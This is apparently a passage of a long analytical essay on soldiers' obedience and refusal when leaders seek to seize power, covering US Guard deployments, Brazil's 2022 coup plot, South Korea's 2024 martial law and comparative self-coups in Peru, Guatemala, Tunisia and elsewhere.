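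Soldiers had little legal reason to refuse, since guarding a federal building is not plainly criminal. A California sergeant who refused that duty in June 2025 would have seen an appeals court side with the president within two weeks. Even if the sergeant had been right about section 12406, the same court would not have agreed until October 2026, probably long after a court-martial had ended the sergeant's career.

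Commanders also told soldiers that some doubtful tasks were legal. Breyer ruled in September 2025 that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act in Los Angeles. The troops' training materials had listed security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control among the tasks the act forbids. But their superiors told them they could perform these four because of a "constitutional exception," which Breyer found did not exist. The appeals court put his ruling on hold, so the question remained unsettled. The episode still illustrates Ghiotto's "gloss of lawfulness," because superiors gave soldiers who had read the correct rule an official reason to ignore it, and few of those soldiers could have known the reason was wrong.

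Newsom could not stop Trump from taking control of the California Guard, and had to persuade a judge to return it. Phil Scott, Vermont's Republican governor, still commanded his state's Guard, so he could decline when the administration asked him to send members to Washington. Other Republican governors agreed to send troops, and Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, supported the use of his state's troops in Illinois. Governors therefore supplied many of the soldiers, and the president needed only a few willing governors to make up for those who refused.

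Courts were most effective when they acted before troops were established in a city. In Portland and Chicago, judges kept soldiers almost entirely off the streets. In Los Angeles, the appeals court sided with Trump early, and soldiers stayed for months. Most had left before the Supreme Court ruled against him.

A court order also works only if soldiers obey it. The day after Immergut blocked the use of Oregon's Guard, the administration sent about 200 federalized California troops to Oregon and prepared to send more from Texas. Immergut held an emergency hearing that Sunday night and extended her order to Guard members from every state. The administration had looked for troops the first order did not cover rather than telling the Oregon Guard to ignore it. This suggests that it either accepted that it had to obey the judge or doubted that commanders would defy her.

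## Two failed seizures of power: Brazil in 2022 and South Korea in 2024

In the American cases, no president ordered officers to overturn an election or close a legislature. In late 2022 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, asked his service chiefs to help him stay in power after losing an election. Two years later South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, sent troops into his country's parliament. Both attempts failed, and courts have convicted both men. Their trials produced testimony from people at almost every level of command, so it is possible to follow each attempt from the president down. But many of these witnesses were defendants or feared becoming defendants, and had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant.

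### Bolsonaro's draft decree

Bolsonaro, a former army captain, lost the election of October 30, 2022, to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. *Bolsonaro es condenado a 27 años y tres meses de cárcel* (Miguel, 2025) reports that prosecutors dated the conspiracy to June 2021, when Lula was beginning to do well in polls. They said it began with a campaign to discredit the voting system. After the election, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside barracks and demanded that the army stop Lula from taking office.

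The plotters wanted a document that would make the seizure of power look legal. Mauro Cid, a lieutenant colonel who was Bolsonaro's aide and later made a plea deal, testified that an adviser brought the president a draft decree. It accused judges of interfering in the election and ordered the arrest of several officials. Cid said Bolsonaro shortened it so that it ordered a new election and the arrest of only Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who headed the electoral court. In January 2023, police found another draft at the home of Bolsonaro's former justice minister. It would have declared a "state of defense," an emergency power, at the electoral court and set up a commission to review the vote.

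On December 7 Bolsonaro presented a draft to his defense minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, and the commanders of the army and navy. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, attended later discussions. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, testified that he told Bolsonaro the army would not take part and warned him of the legal consequences. Baptista Junior recalled Freire Gomes calmly telling Bolsonaro that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes denied threatening an arrest. Both commanders said Freire Gomes refused, and Baptista Junior said he refused too.

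Baptista Junior also testified that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had put his troops at the president's disposal. Garnier denied it. Freire Gomes told the Supreme Court that Garnier had sided with the president, but declined to say that this meant Garnier supported a coup.

On December 14 Nogueira called the three commanders to the defense ministry and presented another version. Baptista Junior testified that he asked whether it would prevent the elected president from taking office. When Nogueira did not answer, Baptista Junior refused to accept a copy and left the room.

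Bolsonaro never signed a decree, so strictly speaking the commanders refused a request, not an order. Refusing a request is easier for an officer and carries no risk of a court-martial. The commanders were also asked at a point where one general's refusal could stop the whole army.

### Pressure on the two who refused

The plotters then tried to change the commanders' minds. Serving officers had already circulated an open letter in late November urging Freire Gomes to act. In messages that police later recovered, Walter Braga Netto, a retired general and Bolsonaro's running mate, called Freire Gomes a coward and told an ally to attack Baptista Junior as a traitor, make life miserable for his family, and praise Garnier. Baptista Junior testified that a member of Congress, Carla Zambelli, asked him at an air force graduation not to abandon the president, and that he replied he would not accept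 a proposal to do anything illegal.

Prosecutors alleged that Bolsonaro also tried to bypass Freire Gomes. On December 9 he met General Estevam Theophilo, who headed the army's land operations command. Cid said that Theophilo was willing to act if the president signed the decree. The Supreme Court acquitted Theophilo in November 2025 for lack of evidence, so it is uncertain whether Bolsonaro had a general who could have moved troops without the army commander.

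Mário Fernandes, a retired general working in the presidency, wrote a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes. He later described it as private thoughts that he had typed up and shown to nobody. Police found that special forces officers had followed Moraes, and that on December 15 several of them took up positions in Brasília to seize him, then called off the operation. Federal police concluded that the wider plot failed because Freire Gomes and most of the army's high command would not join it.

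### The riot of January 8

Bolsonaro flew to Florida on December 30, and Lula took office two days later. On January 8, 2023, thousands of people, many from the camp outside army headquarters in Brasília, stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court. Prosecutors argued that the plotters hoped the chaos would still bring the army into politics. Lula placed the capital's police under federal control rather than issue a decree putting soldiers in charge of order there, so the army had no part in deciding what happened next.

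The army did not join the rioters, but that night soldiers with armored vehicles kept police from entering the camp, to which many rioters had returned. The general responsible for the area said that a raid in the dark could have caused deaths and that Lula had agreed to wait. Police detained more than a thousand people there the next morning, but some rioters had probably left overnight. Lula dismissed the new army commander two weeks later.

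If Freire Gomes had agreed in December, Bolsonaro would probably have signed the decree, and soldiers would have arrested Moraes and occupied the electoral court. Lula could hardly have been inaugurated on January 1. Whether Bolsonaro could have kept power is much less clear. The leaders of Congress and the United States had quickly recognized Lula's victory, and the air force commander opposed the decree. Garnier's support alone would have helped Bolsonaro little, because the navy could not have held Brasília against the army.

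### The convictions and the defense

On September 11, 2025, a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro and seven others by four votes to one. The seven included generals, whom Brazil had never before punished for trying to overthrow a government. ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026) lists the five crimes, which include attempting a coup, attempting to abolish the democratic rule of law by violence, and belonging to an armed criminal organization. Bolsonaro received 27 years and three months, Braga Netto 26 years, Nogueira 19, and Cid two because of his plea deal. Garnier received 24 and is the only armed-forces chief convicted in the case, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Brazil Navy Ex-Chief Gets 24 Years for Coup Plot*. The court later convicted special forces officers and Fernandes as well.

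Bolsonaro admitted discussing emergency measures with the commanders, but said he was looking for options within the constitution and dropped the idea when he found none. His lawyers stressed that he had not signed or ordered anything, that he was abroad on January 8, and that Cid had changed his story. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, accepted much of this. He thought Bolsonaro had at most considered a crime, and that the court had no jurisdiction to try a former president.

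Brazilian law defines these crimes as attempts, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that a coup nearly succeeded, since after a successful one there might be no independent court to hear the case. The defense was right that discussing a crime differs from attempting it, but the majority also considered the decree together with the pressure on the commanders, the assassination plan and the riot. A fairer objection is that Moraes oversaw the case although he was one of the plot's intended victims. This gave Bolsonaro's supporters a reason to distrust the verdict, though it does not make the generals' testimony false.

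Bolsonaro, now 71, is serving his sentence at home because of poor health. In 2026 Congress enacted a law that changes how judges calculate sentences for these crimes, which could also benefit more than 450 people jailed over the January 8 riot. By December 6, six of the Supreme Court's ten justices, including Moraes, had voted to uphold it (The Straits Times, *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law*, 2026). The law does not shorten any sentence automatically (Mann, *Brazil Court Weighs Bolsonaro Sentence Law*, 2026), and Moraes is expected to decide how much it reduces Bolsonaro's sentence. Bolsonaro has also asked the court to annul his conviction, which the prosecutor general opposes (Sputnik Brasil, *PGR se manifesta contra revisão de condenação de Jair Bolsonaro*, 2026).

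### What the Brazilian commanders left undone

Freire Gomes and Baptista Junior refused in private and told nobody who could have stopped the plot. Neither described the meetings to police until investigators questioned them in early 2024. After they refused, the president stayed in office, the navy commander kept his post, and special forces officers continued to follow a judge. The two commanders knew that the president wanted to cancel an election, though there is no good evidence that they knew of the assassination plan.

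They had some reason to keep quiet in December. Bolsonaro could have dismissed them and appointed more willing successors, and he had also appointed the prosecutor general. A public accusation might have divided the army while he still commanded it. These were reasonable grounds for silence in the last weeks of his term, but they do not explain a year of silence after Lula took over.

The commanders' tolerance of the camps is harder to excuse. The camps stood on or beside military land, often for more than two months, while campers asked soldiers to overthrow an elected government. On November 11, 2022, all three commanders signed a statement that condemned excesses by protesters but also criticized officials who might restrict people's rights. Many campers took it as encouragement. Clearing the camps against Bolsonaro's wishes would have meant resisting a president who was still lawfully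 in command, the kind of disobedience that defenders of civilian control fear. But the commanders could at least have said publicly that the army would not do what the campers were asking, as the US Army's leaders did in December 2020 about proposals to rerun the election.

Bolsonaro's request for the commanders' consent also treated them as having the power to decide whether the election counted. They were right to refuse, but a democracy is already in trouble when the losing candidate consults the army about the result.

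### Martial law in Seoul

Yoon gave most of his generals no chance to discuss the plan as a group. At about 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, he declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the government. He also cited unverified claims of election fraud as a reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role*.

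South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. It does not let the president suspend the legislature, and he must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it. Yoon therefore needed to prevent a majority of at least 151 legislators from meeting and voting to lift it.

The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court found Yoon had also approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. On December 4, 2026, the court sentenced Yoon and his defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 23 years each, and Yeo In-hyung, who headed the Defense Counterintelligence Command, to ten. The head of the drone command received a suspended sentence. Soldiers who launch a drone toward an enemy have no obvious reason to suspect that their president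 wants a pretext for attacking parliament, so they are very unlikely to refuse.

Only a few officers helped prepare for martial law. According to *Martial Law Commanders All Sentenced to Prison* (Choi, 2026), Yeo had met Yoon and Kim several times, and his notes listed 14 people to arrest, places to hold them, and the election commission's servers to seize. The day before the declaration, Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, wrote a note about sending a counterterrorism unit to seal off the assembly. The army chief of staff, Park An-su, seems to have had no part in the planning, but after Yoon named him martial law commander on the night of the declaration, he issued a decree banning all political activity and asked the police chief to block access to the assembly.

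| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 11:00 | The decree banning political activity takes effect |
| About 11:37 | Police close the assembly's gates to everyone, including legislators, for the second time |
| About 11:50 | The first special forces helicopters land at the assembly |
| About 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
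| 1:01 | All 190 legislators present vote to end martial law |
| About 4:30 | Yoon announces that he is lifting it, and his cabinet agrees |

Prosecutors counted nearly 700 soldiers at the assembly, and others went to the election commission. Legislators climbed the fences to get in while crowds surrounded military vehicles. Parliamentary staff blocked corridors with furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers.

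Several commanders say Yoon then phoned them directly. Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the Special Warfare Command, testified that around 12:30 Yoon told him there was not yet a quorum and that his men should break down the door and drag out the people inside. The court in Lee's case found that Yoon had told Lee to go into the chamber and have legislators carried out one by one. Yoon's side denies this. Kim Yong-hyun told the Constitutional Court that the president had wanted troops ("yowon") removed, not legislators ("uiwon"), to prevent injuries in the crowd. The two words sound alike in Korean, but several officers would have had to mishear Yoon in separate calls.

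### What slowed the soldiers

The soldiers never reached the chamber in time, but they had many reasons for being slow:

| Cause | What happened | Was it refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary procedure** | Officers held up the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain why they needed to enter restricted airspace | No |
| **Secrecy and poor planning** | Many soldiers learned of martial law from the news or on the way, and some expected a mission against North Korea | No |
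| **Obstruction** | Crowds and staff blocked vehicles, doors and corridors | No |
| **Limits from above** | Park banned stun guns and blank rounds, and Lee told his troops to go unarmed | No, but it reduced the harm |
| **Legal objections** | Counterintelligence officers objected to seizing the election commission's computers | Partly |
| **Stopping an order** | Field officers did not pass on or carry out instructions to remove legislators | Yes |

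The clearest account of refusal comes from Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander. He testified in 2025 that he received an order to drag out legislators and did not pass it on to his men. If that was disobedience, he said, the court should punish him. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that Lee ordered him to bring legislators out. Cho replied that his unit could not do this and asked Lee to reconsider, then told the troops following his unit not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the assembly.

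Kwak also says he decided not to carry out Yoon's instruction. But the general who led one of his brigades testified that Kwak had passed it on to him, and the court that tried Kwak found that he had played the leading part in trying to stop the vote. Some soldiers kept working against the assembly even after the vote. A special forces team cut power to part of the building a few minutes later.

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police did their jobs. The judges who sentenced Lee gave much the same explanation for why his troops had used no direct force. "Passive" describes most of this conduct well. A soldier who walks slowly toward a crowd may object to his orders, but he may also be confused, frightened of hurting someone, or waiting to see who wins.

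The helicopter delay may have mattered more than any refusal. If the special forces had landed by 11:10, they would have reached the building when few legislators were inside. The officers who delayed them applied a rule about flights over Seoul and asked a question that the people in charge did not want to answer. These officers did not have to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

If the soldiers had obeyed Yoon, they could probably have prevented a majority from voting that night. Martial law would have continued, and arrest teams were already looking for politicians. Prosecutors said the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, checked whether prisons had room for critics, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s ex-justice minister jailed for 25 years over martial law bid* (2026). Special forces could easily have killed people if they had removed legislators by force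 with thousands of angry citizens outside. Yoon was already unpopular, and he might still have fallen to mass protests or a divided army. But he would have had days or weeks to jail his opponents and produce "evidence" of election fraud from the seized computers.

After the legislators voted, an aide who was in Lee's car overheard the president say he could declare martial law again, according to the aide's testimony. Yoon held out for more than three hours before lifting it. By then the troops had left the assembly, so to try again he would have had to persuade commanders to send them back in defiance of a clear vote.

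### The trials in South Korea

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to paralyze parliament and arrest politicians. Yoon says he only wanted to warn the opposition, and prosecutors are again asking for the death penalty on appeal (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The appeal ruling is due on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

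One of Yoon's other sentences became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. In September, an appeals court acquitted him of perjury, accepting that he had intended to hold a cabinet meeting before declaring martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026).

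The officers who sent or led troops received long sentences at their first trials:

| Officer | Post that night | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of counterintelligence | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of capital defense | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of military intelligence | 12 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae | Colonel, special forces unit at the assembly | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief and martial law commander | 10 years |
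| Lee Sang-hyun | Brigadier general, special forces brigade at the assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of special forces | 9 years |

A court sentenced the five most senior officers on September 21, 2026, saying they had "abandoned the military's political neutrality," according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for 20 to 30 years. Kwak received the shortest term because he had confessed early and testified consistently. The judges also gave Park credit for banning stun guns. Kim Hyun-tae and Lee Sang-hyun had been sentenced in August, according to Yoon Jun-ho's *Court Sentences Kim Hyun-tae to 12 Years* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *Heavy Sentences for Former Officers* (2026) reports that some of the lower-ranking officers tried with them were acquitted.

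These sentences should change how future officers judge their own risk, since they now know that a failed self-coup can put a colonel in prison for a decade. The sentences also punish men who obeyed orders and say they did not understand what they were joining. The court accepted that Park had not helped plan martial law, but he could read the decree he issued, and any general can see without legal advice that banning the legislature's work is an attack on it.

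### The colonel at the bridge

Cho's case is much harder. Many South Koreans admired him for stopping his troops at Seogang Bridge, and the first special counsel decided not to charge him. But in August 2026 a second special counsel indicted him for taking part in the insurrection. Seoul Shinmun's *Special Counsel Indicts Colonel Cho Sung-hyun* (2026) reports the allegation that he had earlier ordered troops to the assembly and told them to prepare batons. Hankyoreh 21's *Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's Day* describes the public as divided over whether investigating him was principled or excessive. His trial opened in November.

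Prosecutors are right that if an officer can erase his part in an insurrection by stopping halfway, he can obey until he sees which side is winning. But Cho says he stopped before the vote, when the president could still have won. Most officers who refuse in a fast-moving crisis will already have obeyed some orders, because they learn what the mission is only as it unfolds. If the law treats them like those who carried on, an officer who realizes what the mission is on the way to parliament has less reason to turn around. A sensible rule would reduce or remove the punishment for anyone who stops while doing so can still affect the outcome.

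Yoo Jae-won, a counterintelligence colonel, was another reluctant officer. He objected to an unlawful order to secure a computer room at the election commission and did little to carry it out, but the military still suspended him for two months for his part in martial law. A court canceled the suspension in September 2026, and Seoul Shinmun's *Court Cancels Discipline of Counterintelligence Colonel* (2026) describes him as the first officer to win such a case.

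### Where each order stopped

| Level | Brazil, 2022 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense minister** | Presented the decree to the commanders | Helped plan martial law |
| **Senior commanders** | Army and air force refused; navy reportedly agreed | Sent their units |
| **Staff and lawyers** | Had no order to review | Delayed the helicopters and objected to seizing computers |
| **Field officers and troops** | Received no order | Deployed, then held back |
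| **Legislature** | Did not have to act | Voted while soldiers were in the building |

Brazil's check was safer because it worked before any soldiers left their barracks, but it depended on very few people. If Bolsonaro had appointed a different army commander, the decision would have fallen to colonels and captains, as it did in Seoul. South Korea's check involved far more people, and no single appointment could have removed it. But it began only after troops were on their way to parliament, and it needed legislators and citizens willing to reach it before them.

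The two presidents' methods help explain the difference. Bolsonaro spent weeks seeking the army's agreement, which gave Freire Gomes time to refuse and left evidence that was later used to convict Bolsonaro. Yoon confided in a few commanders and surprised the rest, so the army's leaders had no chance to refuse together, but the secrecy also left troops confused and helicopters late. A president who told his generals as little as Yoon did but prepared his units better would be harder to stop than either of them.

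## Why some armies back a president's seizure of power and others do not

Brazil's army commander refused to help his president seize power, while South Korea's senior commanders obeyed theirs and sent their units to parliament. Elsewhere, some armies have backed such a seizure and others have refused, and Peru's has done both.

### Four presidents and their armies

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990 with few allies in Congress, an economic crisis and a major insurgency. On April 5, 1992, after Congress resisted giving him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism, he closed it, suspended the constitution and fired the country's top judges. The armed forces backed him as an institution, and tanks surrounded the congressional building to keep legislators out. Voters approved a new constitution with a stronger presidency in 1993 and reelected Fujimori in 1995 (Cameron 1998, *Presidential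 Coups d’État and Regime Change*).

Thirty years later another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, tried something similar. On December 7, 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, he announced on television that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree. The armed forces and police said in a joint statement that they would not support any act against the constitution. Nobody had closed the Congress building, so legislators met and removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6. Police arrested him the same afternoon.

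In Guatemala, Jorge Serrano copied Fujimori on May 25, 1993. He dissolved Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, suspended constitutional rights, and dismissed the attorney general and the human rights ombudsman, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *The collapse of Constitutional order in Guatemala* (1993). The army went along at first but abandoned him within about a week, and he went into exile.

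Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister in July 2021. Soldiers shut the parliament building and turned away the speaker. Saied then rewrote the constitution to expand his powers.

| | Peru 1992 | Guatemala 1993 | Tunisia 2021 | Peru 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army** | Backed the president | Went along, then withdrew | Shut parliament | Refused support |
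| **Public** | Mostly in favor | Organized against him | Mostly in favor | Mostly against him |
| **Courts and legislature** | Shut down | Constitutional Court ruled against him | Parliament shut; no constitutional court existed | Congress voted him out |
| **Foreign governments** | Won new elections, but not his removal | Pressed hard within days | Cut some aid, slowly | Had little time to act |

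### What officers stood to gain

Grewal found that takeovers by elected leaders are more common where past dictators kept the army weak. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (2024), he gives two reasons. A president can offer a neglected army less to win its support, because it has so little to begin with. Officers long kept away from power are also more likely to believe that a professional soldier should obey the president, even if ordered to shut parliament.

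Before his self-coup, Saied had made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of much of the response to Covid-19, and promoted top officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held. Grewal thinks even one ministry was a major gain for an army that dictators had kept weak for decades.

Grewal developed this theory from 140 interviews in Egypt and 140 in Tunisia, then tested it on data from other countries. As Brookings explains, he measures an army's past power by the share of the budget the previous dictator spent on it. This is a sensible proxy for the power of the army a democracy inherits, but it does not measure what officers think decades later when a president asks for their support.

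Grewal built the theory partly on Tunisia, so it naturally fits that case. Peru is a harder test, and the theory does poorly there. Peru's army had governed from 1968 to 1980, so it was neither neglected nor apolitical, yet it supported Fujimori. By 2022 it had served elected governments for two decades, which should have made it more deferential, but it refused to back Castillo.

Self-interest in a broader sense is a better explanation. In 1992 the Peruvian army was fighting a brutal war against the Shining Path insurgents and had reason to want fewer legal limits, which Fujimori's new system gave it. Cameron reports that military courts gained the power to try civilians for treason and terrorism, and repeatedly ignored civilian judges' writs of habeas corpus, which require the authorities to justify a detention. When he wrote, the Congress elected in 1995 had not investigated a single case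 of wrongdoing by the armed forces. A powerful army, like a weak one, can therefore benefit from a self-coup, provided the president offers it something it lacks.

Castillo had offered officers little and had annoyed some of them. In 2021 two service chiefs said he had dismissed them because they would not promote officers whom his aides favored. The Kellogg Institute's *Supporters or Bystanders?*, a research project on Latin American armies, proposes that officers may resist a president's attempts to bring them under his personal control when those attempts threaten the army's interests. If so, favoritism is risky for a president as well as useful.

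Interests are a problematic explanation for an army's decision because they are easy to find afterward. If Peru's army had supported Castillo, scholars could have pointed to the promotions he was trying to hand out.

### Popularity

Public opinion matches the final outcome in all four cases. Large majorities of Peruvians approved of Fujimori's self-coup, and Tunisians celebrated Saied's in the streets. Guatemalan business leaders, unions and civic groups united against Serrano. Castillo's approval rating was only about 30% when he announced his self-coup.

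Officers have practical reasons to care whether the public supports a seizure of power. Troops who close a parliament that most people despise will probably not have to shoot anyone, and the president may well win a referendum that makes the closure look democratic. Fujimori used polls for the same purpose. Cameron cites the political scientist Catherine Conaghan, who argued that evidence of public support let Fujimori present a breach of the constitution as a democratic act.

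Castillo's opponents in Congress were even less popular than he was. Only about one Peruvian in ten approved of Congress in 2022, so an army guided by public opinion might have stood aside while he closed it. After his arrest, people in the poorer south, where he had won most of his votes, protested for weeks, and soldiers and police killed nearly fifty of them. The armed forces had refused to help Castillo against Congress in December but were willing to use deadly force for his successor, so their refusal is little evidence of how they treat citizens in general.

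Guatemala's army also went along with Serrano for several days before public opposition had fully organized. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori* (1993) reported that the capital was quiet on the second day and that one street vendor hoped the president was getting tougher on crime. Popularity may affect how long an army supports a self-coup more than whether it supports one initially.

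### Who counts as the lawful authority

An officer who wants to refuse a president needs another authority he can claim to obey. Guatemala's Constitutional Court became that authority when it declared President Serrano's measures void, although he had just dissolved the court. It then ordered the defense and interior ministers to help enforce its decision (*The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*, IACL-AIDC Blog). About a week after the self-coup began, the defense minister announced that, in accordance with the ruling, Serrano was out of office.

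The generals may only have used the court as cover. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1993) argued that the high command had helped plan Serrano's self-coup and then carried out a second coup by changing sides, which American reporters mistook for the return of democracy. Earlier, an analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor suspected that the army was keeping a low profile so that the public would welcome military rule if Serrano failed.

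The army's response to the court's next ruling is better evidence that the court mattered. The vice-president, Gustavo Espina, tried to take over, and the defense minister, José García Samayoa, backed him immediately because, according to Envío, Espina was a great friend of the army. Legislators boycotted the vote to confirm Espina, and the Constitutional Court ruled him ineligible. On June 5 Congress instead chose Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman whom Serrano had dismissed and whose job had included investigating abuses by soldiers. The generals accepted him, although they had not wanted him as president. The court was not the only pressure on them, but if they had merely been using the judges, they would have had no reason to accept the second ruling.

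A legislature's judgment against a president can also have no effect. After Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, members met elsewhere in Lima, declared him removed, and swore in his vice-president, Máximo San Román, but the army ignored them. Tunisia's constitution allowed the president to take exceptional measures in an emergency and gave a constitutional court the power to review them after thirty days. Politicians had argued for years over who should sit on that court and had never created it, so no judge could give Tunisian officers a final ruling that Saied had exceeded his powers.

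Grewal recommends legal channels for armies and parliaments to refer doubtful orders to judges. Such channels would have helped in Tunisia if the judges could have answered within hours.

A court can stop a president even when the army backs him. In February 2020 El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, entered the Legislative Assembly with about fifty armed soldiers and police and gave its members a week to approve a security loan. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count this as a failed self-coup because he withdrew his threat after the Supreme Court ruled against him. The next year Bukele overcame this opposition without soldiers. His party won a large majority in the assembly, and on its first day the new assembly replaced the judges of the court's constitutional chamber.

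### What other commanders will do

Even an officer who thinks the president is breaking the law has to consider whether he will be refusing alone. Suppose five commanders all dislike an order to close parliament. The first will refuse whatever the others do. The second will refuse if one colleague already has, the third if two have, and so on. The first commander's refusal leads the second to refuse, then the third, until all five have refused. If the president had replaced the first commander with a loyalist, none of them would have refused, even though the other four would dislike the order as much as before.

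Officers decide whether to back a president partly by judging what other officers will do, so two armies with nearly identical opinions can behave in opposite ways. Public statements by commanders matter because they show officers how others are likely to act. When the heads of Peru's armed forces and police declared their position together in 2022, officers learned that they would not be alone in ignoring Castillo. When the armed forces endorsed Fujimori early in his 1992 seizure of power, officers with doubts had reason to expect little support if they resisted. Even so, in November 1992 a retired general, Jaime Salinas, and a group of officers plotted to remove Fujimori and restore the constitution. The army arrested them.

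Guatemala's army was divided, and each officer in a divided army has reason to wait. This may be why the army changed sides only after a week, when most other institutions had already taken a public position. But researchers rarely know what officers expected of one another at the time, because most of the evidence comes from interviews or trials held after the officers knew who had won.

### Foreign pressure

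Foreign governments can give an army reason not to back a president's seizure of power, especially if the army relies on their aid or training. Grewal cites reports that American pressure was decisive in persuading Brazil's generals not to support Bolsonaro, although the commanders who refused him gave legal reasons when they testified. In Guatemala, foreign pressure mounted within days, and the United States restored its aid after de León took office. Businesses, courts and protesters also opposed the seizure of power there, so nobody can say how much the aid contributed.

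Peru and Tunisia show the limits of foreign pressure. Fujimori agreed under such pressure to elect a new Congress in November 1992, but he kept his power and the army's support. After Saied's self-coup, the United States gradually halved its military aid to Tunisia. Grewal thinks this was too little to change the calculations of Saied or his officers. The State Department also certified to Congress that Tunisia's army remained apolitical and professional, even though the army had shut the parliament.

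The United States and other donors often have laws that suspend aid after a military coup, but most have no such rule for self-coups, in which a leader seizes more power. The US law now also covers civilian coups in which soldiers play a decisive part, but Grewal points out that it still applies only to the removal of an elected leader. He wants the law to cover self-coups too, and wants governments to apply it quickly.

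Some statistical evidence supports a stricter response from donors. Goldsmith, who has compiled the longest list of self-coups, finds in an illustrative analysis that countries that received more economic aid after a self-coup were less likely to hold competitive elections. But a threat to cut aid has to reach officers before they act, and Castillo's 2022 attempt in Peru was over in about two hours.

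### Obedience as a professional duty

One Tunisian general told Grewal that calling Saied's order unconstitutional would have been "intervention into the political arena," and asked whether that would have been better for the country. He was following what officers are usually taught about civilian control. Officers in more political armies have fewer qualms about refusing a president, which Grewal thinks helped in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil. His newer paper, *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups*, describes such an army as another political actor whose consent the president needs. It also introduces a dataset of how armies have behaved in self-coups around the world, which should test his theory better than a few famous cases can.

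Democracies should not want political armies, because the habit of judging presidents makes officers likely not only to refuse a self-coup but also to attempt a coup. Grewal proposes teaching professional soldiers that helping with a self-coup is unprofessional, for example in the courses the United States runs for foreign officers.

Cameron doubts that an army can stay out of politics once a president breaks the law. He argues that the high command must then choose between its commander-in-chief and the constitution, even if the constitution tells soldiers to stay out of politics. The Tunisian general's decision to obey was political too.

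Russia's army set a condition for backing President Boris Yeltsin in 1993, after he dissolved a parliament elected in Soviet times and its members barricaded themselves in the parliament building. The defense minister, Pavel Grachev, refused to fire on the building without a direct written order, which gave him some legal protection. Yeltsin provided one, and tanks shelled the building on October 4.

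### How often self-coups succeed

Estimates of how often self-coups succeed vary widely. In Asia Times, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright report that elected leaders have attempted 46 self-coups since 1945 and that more than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Pion-Berlin and colleagues find a much lower success rate in democracies. In their data, presidents of democracies succeeded in two of seven attempts, though both attempts in parliamentary democracies succeeded, and dictators who already controlled most institutions succeeded in 18 of 21.

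The two studies differ mostly in how many successes they count. If more than four-fifths of Chin and Wright's 46 attempts succeeded, they count at least 37 successes and at most nine failures. Pion-Berlin and colleagues, who compare nine democracies, list three or four successes and six failures. Chin and Wright include attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, and only a quarter of their cases involved a declaration of emergency. Leaders can often use police and loyal officials to attack parties or interfere in elections, so the high success rate is weak evidence of how soldiers respond to an order to close parliament.

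Goldsmith combined eight earlier datasets with his own research and lists 147 confirmed self-coups and another 90 cases that did not fully meet his criteria. He notes that scholars do not even agree on where and when self-coups have happened.

Figures on military support are scarcer, and the main ones come from the same nine democracies, where no president succeeded in seizing power without the army's support. According to an analysis of South Korea from the German research institute GIGA, scholars agree that a self-coup needs "at least tacit support" from the security forces. This is probably true but hard to test, because almost any army that fails to stop a successful self-coup can be said to have tacitly supported it.

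A list of attempted self-coups may understate how often armies prevent them, because presidents who expect the army to refuse may never try. Suppose that 100 presidents would like to close their legislatures. Eighty expect the army to refuse, so they do nothing. Twenty expect it to help, and sixteen of them succeed. The list would show a success rate of 80% and omit the 80 legislatures that fear of refusal had protected. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study, finds this kind of selection in ordinary coups, where plotters' chances of success strongly affect whether they try. Nobody knows how many presidents have considered a self-coup and given up, or whether the army deterred them.

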